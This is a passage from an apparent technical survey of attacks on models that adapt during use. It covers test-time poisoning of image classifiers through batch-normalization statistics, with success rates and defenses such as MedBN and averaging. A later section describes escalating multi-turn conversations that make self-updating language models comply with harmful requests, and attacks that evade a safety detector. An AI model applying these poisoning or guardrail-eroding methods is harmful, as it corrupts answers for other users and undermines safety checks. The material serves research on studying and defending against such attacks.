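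The 2023 preprint used Tramèr's result to check TLDR. Palumbo and colleagues gave 79% as the upper limit and noted that their score, then 73.9%, was below it. The 2024 version reports 81.6% and omits the check. Exceeding the old limit makes an independent attack on the larger network more important, but it doesn't prove that the new score is wrong, since Tramèr's result concerns static models, which had improved in the meantime.

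## Attacks that exploit the adaptation itself

In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker wants the defender to misclassify the inputs that the attacker altered. If the defender learns from its test inputs, an attacker can also submit a few images that change its answers to other users' unaltered images. Researchers call this test-time poisoning. A static model doesn't have this weakness, because its answer to one image doesn't depend on which other images arrive.

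Most of the evidence concerns test-time adaptation, which isn't designed to resist attacks. But DENT uses the same kind of update, and any defense that trains on a shared batch could have the same problem.

### How a few inputs change everyone's answers

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal signal z. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

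$$z' = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here μ is the signal's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. A static network uses the mean and standard deviation from training. Many adaptation methods recompute both on the test batch so that, for example, a set of unusually dark photographs doesn't shift every signal.

Suppose a signal has the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on ten images, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The network classifies an image as a truck if its rescaled signal is above zero and as a horse otherwise. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, so the image with value 8 has a rescaled value of 1.2 and is classified as a truck.

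The attacker controls the images with values 4 and 6 and replaces them with two extreme images, each with value 25. This raises the mean to 9 and the standard deviation to 8.4. The image with value 8 is unchanged, but its rescaled value is now −0.1, so the network classifies it as a horse.

A real network has thousands of such signals, and the attacker can influence them only by changing pixels. But PGD can search for pixel changes that shift many signals in a harmful direction at once. If the method also takes a gradient step on the batch, the attacker's images influence that step too.

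### Measured harm in a shared batch

In 2023, Wu and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed RMC, measured this effect with their Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker knows the current model and sees every image in the batch, but can alter only a few images of their own. The attacker runs PGD on those images and recomputes the batch statistics at every step. In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the network assign a chosen wrong class to one particular image belonging to someone else.

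The tests used CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, copies of standard image collections with added noise, blur, snow and similar damage. Each batch had 200 images. Against a method that only recomputes the batch statistics, the attack succeeded this often:

| Attacker's images in the batch | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Not reported | 80.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 55.5% | 100% |
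| 40 | 92.8% | Not reported |

Five other methods also took a gradient step, which helped only a little. On ImageNet-C, with ten images from the attacker, the attack still succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against each method.

The attacker's images could contain anything in these tests, so a person might have noticed them. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to 8/255, 32 images were enough for nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C. They also tried to cause as many errors as possible on the rest of the batch, and 20 attacker's images raised the error rate there from 47.8% to 79.0% on ImageNet-C.

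The attacker can avoid causing such a rise, which an operator might notice. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the attack designed to also keep predictions on the other images correct succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on those images fell by only about two percentage points.

### An attacker who can't see the other inputs

Su and colleagues argued that such results overstate the danger. Their attacker sees neither other users' images nor the model's current parameters, and plans the attack on a copy trained on the model's answers. In their tests, the attacker's images apparently arrived in separate batches from other users' images, so they could only harm those users through changes that the model carried over between batches.

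They designed two kinds of poisoned image. One makes the model very uncertain while ruling out the correct class, which produces large, misleading updates. The other makes the model confidently wrong, so a filter that removes uncertain images lets it through. The table gives error rates on other users' CIFAR-10-C images. The middle column shows Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted to the new restrictions.

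| Method | No attack | Earlier attack, restricted | Most harmful attack tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static model | 43.8% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| TENT, which makes predictions more confident | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which also skips uncertain images | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA, which averages the model over time | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| ROID, which also averages over time | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

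So the danger depends heavily on the adaptation method. Poisoning made TENT much worse than a model that never adapts, while CoTTA and ROID kept almost all of their advantage over that model. The attacker also has to tailor the poisoned images to the method. Images with uncertain predictions, which badly damaged TENT, raised EATA's error only to 29.7%, while images misclassified with high confidence raised it to 45.2%.

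Su and colleagues also used GMSA to make the poisoned images. This raised TENT's error from 19.7% to 38.8%, about a third of the increase their own attack caused. GMSA is designed to find images that the adapted model will misclassify, which aren't necessarily the ones that most harm its answers for other people.

The attacker in these tests knew little but had a lot of power. It supplied half of the images and could change each pixel in them by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255. A customer who sends a small share of a service's traffic would probably do less damage.

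The weak results for the earlier attack also don't show that hiding the parameters is enough, because the attacker could no longer see the other images and apparently no longer shared a batch with them. *MedBN* reports a test that withheld only the current parameters. An attacker using the initial model still succeeded 53.7% of the time against TENT, compared with 72.4% for an attacker using the current model.

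### What the defender carries over

DENT resets its model after every batch, so a poisoned batch can't affect the next one. If a defender keeps its updates, a poisoned batch can affect people who never share a batch with the attacker, but the defender can also use the earlier updates to dampen sudden changes.

In the batch normalization example, suppose the defender computes each new mean as 80% of the old mean plus 20% of the current batch's mean. One attacked batch then moves the mean only from 5 to 5.8, and the image with value 8 is still classified as a truck. If the attacker repeats the attack in every batch, the mean passes 8 at the seventh batch and the image is classified as a horse. The attacker has to keep attacking after that, because a single clean batch would bring the mean back to about 7.5.

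*MedBN* includes experiments with this kind of averaging. On CIFAR-10-C, when the attacker controlled 40 of the 200 images in a batch, a single targeted attack succeeded 83.9% of the time against a method that used only the current batch's statistics, and 18.2% of the time against one that averaged them with those from earlier batches.

Repeated attacks that tried to cause errors on all the other images did more damage. When the attacker poisoned every batch instead of one, the averaging method's error rose from 21.7% to 28.8%. But error also rose from 31.0% to 35.3% for the method that keeps nothing between batches and so can't accumulate damage. Therefore, probably only about three points of the averaging method's seven-point increase came from damage carried over between batches.

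### Medians and other countermeasures

*MedBN* replaces the batch mean with the median. An attacker can move a mean arbitrarily far with a single extreme value, but the median stays within the range of the remaining values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of them all. In the example, the two images with value 25 move the median only from 5 to 6, so the image with value 8 stays above the center and is still classified as a truck.

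The attacker can still move the median anywhere within the range of ordinary values, and *MedBN* still measures the spread with an average. In the example, the spread around the median rises to 8.9, which shrinks the truck's rescaled value from 1.2 to 0.2. If the network required at least 0.5 to answer "truck", the attack would still succeed. Using a median for the spread as well gave a strong defense, but accuracy dropped substantially.

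Even so, MedBN greatly lowered the measured success rate of targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, the rate fell from 83.9% to 19.2% when 40 of the 200 images came from the attacker. On ImageNet-C, it fell from 97.8% to 0.4% with 20 images from the attacker. Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate on ImageNet-C by about three percentage points. The protection weakens as the attacker's share grows, and with 80 images from the attacker on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 38.3% of the time.

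The attacker in these results already knows about MedBN and recomputes the median at every step. *MedBN* also reports a test it calls adaptive, which adds a penalty to keep the median of the attacker's images close to that of the others. With the penalty, the attack on TENT with MedBN succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% without it. The penalty also weakened the attack on ordinary batch normalization, from 72.4% to 31.9%. Because the penalty mostly restricted the attacker, the 7.5% figure is not evidence that MedBN can withstand a better attack.

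*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* describes a newer attack in which the attacker knows the initial model but not the adaptation method, and practises on many simulated batches made from their own images. The attack aims to redirect predictions only for images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch. It keeps other predictions close to normal so that a monitor won't detect a surplus of one class. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time and remained effective against existing defenses, which gives reason to doubt those defenses more generally. The victims' images are slightly altered in this attack, since each contains the trigger.

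Other countermeasures make the model depend less on its batch. Wu and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network and mixed the batch statistics with those from training. On ImageNet-C, this reduced the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20%. Adversarial training alone gave less protection, and attacks using 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

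Su and colleagues added protections to TENT one at a time and measured the error under their two attacks on CIFAR-10-C:

| Protection | Confidently wrong images | Uncertain images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Skip uncertain images | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Also compare altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also average the model over time | 20.2% | 19.8% |

With all three protections, the error was almost the same as TENT's 19.7% without an attack. But Su and colleagues ran the same two attacks against every combination, so an attacker who planned for all three together might do better.

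### Choosing the order of the inputs

An attacker can also exploit the links between inputs in a batch by choosing which ones arrive together. Chen and colleagues did this to DENT by sorting up to 256 altered images by class. DENT processed 128 images at a time, so a full set made two batches, each with images from only about half of the ten classes.

In tests on seven networks, DENT's lowest robust accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower when the attacker sorted the images than when they were in their natural order. With sorted images, it was also 2.5 to 7.7 points below the robust accuracy of the same networks without DENT. One network had 58.0% robust accuracy without DENT. With DENT, it had 59.3% in the natural order and 50.3% with sorted images.

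The likely cause is the term that discourages DENT from giving every image in a batch the same class. This term helps when a batch contains all ten classes in similar numbers, but when half of them are missing, it can push correct predictions toward the missing classes. Chen and colleagues didn't report DENT's accuracy on sorted images without perturbations, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the order alone. If most of it does, DENT could fail without any attacker, for instance when a camera films one kind of object for an hour.

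### Language models that learn during use

Some language models also update themselves on the text they receive. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat service that trains a small set of extra parameters on each user message and keeps them until the conversation ends. The attacker knows that the service adapts but not how. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers prepared a twelve-message conversation that moved gradually from a harmless question to the request. They sent the same messages to a model that adapted and to one that didn't.

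Adaptation made the four tested models more likely to comply. An attack counted as successful if any of ten sampled answers to the final request was harmful. By this measure, adaptation raised the success rate by 22 percentage points on average, and from 20% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the increase disappeared when the model answered the same messages but trained on other text, so the increase came mainly from what the model learned and not just from the conversation.

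This attack doesn't reach other users, because the extra parameters belong to one conversation. It was fairly simple, since the attacker wrote all the messages in advance and never simulated the updates. A separate model that screened incoming messages flagged every attack before the final request. An attacker could try to disguise the messages, but the updates gave no consistent advantage in two kinds of conversation that avoided explicit harmful requests.

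*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) deals with language models that train on text chosen by the attacker and then reset after each answer. The paper's detector, which flags unusual changes in how well the model predicts text, missed every successful attack that Feng and colleagues ran on one of the four models.

Damage can spread further when a model learns from a shared pool of questions. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times and gets a reward for each answer that matches its most common one. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that adds harmful requests combined with reasoning problems to the pool. In one test with Llama-3-8B, harmful answers became somewhat more common for the first 100 steps, then returned to their original rate. Accuracy on mathematics problems, which the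 training was supposed to improve, did not increase.

The prompt-tuning defenses for CLIP adapt to one image at a time. If they discard the tuned prompt afterwards, one user's image can't affect the answer to another's.

### Why the abstention guarantees limit this harm

Rejectron also faces an attacker who can put anything into the batch, but its guarantee limits how much the attacker can harm unaltered inputs. This is partly because the learner uses the batch only to decide which inputs to reject and never to change its classifier h. An attacker may get an unaltered truck rejected but can't make h label it a horse. The equivalent in the batch normalization example would be keeping the mean of 5 from training.

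Another assumption, that the unaltered inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, limits how many of them the attacker can get rejected. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it is unlikely to reject many other inputs from that distribution, no matter how much of the batch the attacker controls.

The images in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C violate this assumption, because the damage makes them different from the training images. Rejectron could reject all of them, as its one-round version did with slightly brightened traffic signs. Keeping h fixed would still prevent the attacker from changing any answers, but it would lose the accuracy gained by adapting. On CIFAR-10-C, the static model's error was 43.8%, while the four adaptive methods in the table had errors between 16% and 20% without an attack.

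A learner can let the batch influence its classifier and still limit the harm an attacker can do. In the doubled-radius theorem for bounded perturbations, the learner chooses a classifier after seeing the batch, and the error bound also covers the unaltered inputs. The classifier must come from a limited class and label every training example correctly, so with enough data the attacker can't steer the learner to one with high error. TENT doesn't check its updates against labeled examples, so nothing in its rule stops an attacker from steering it toward a model that fails on ordinary inputs.
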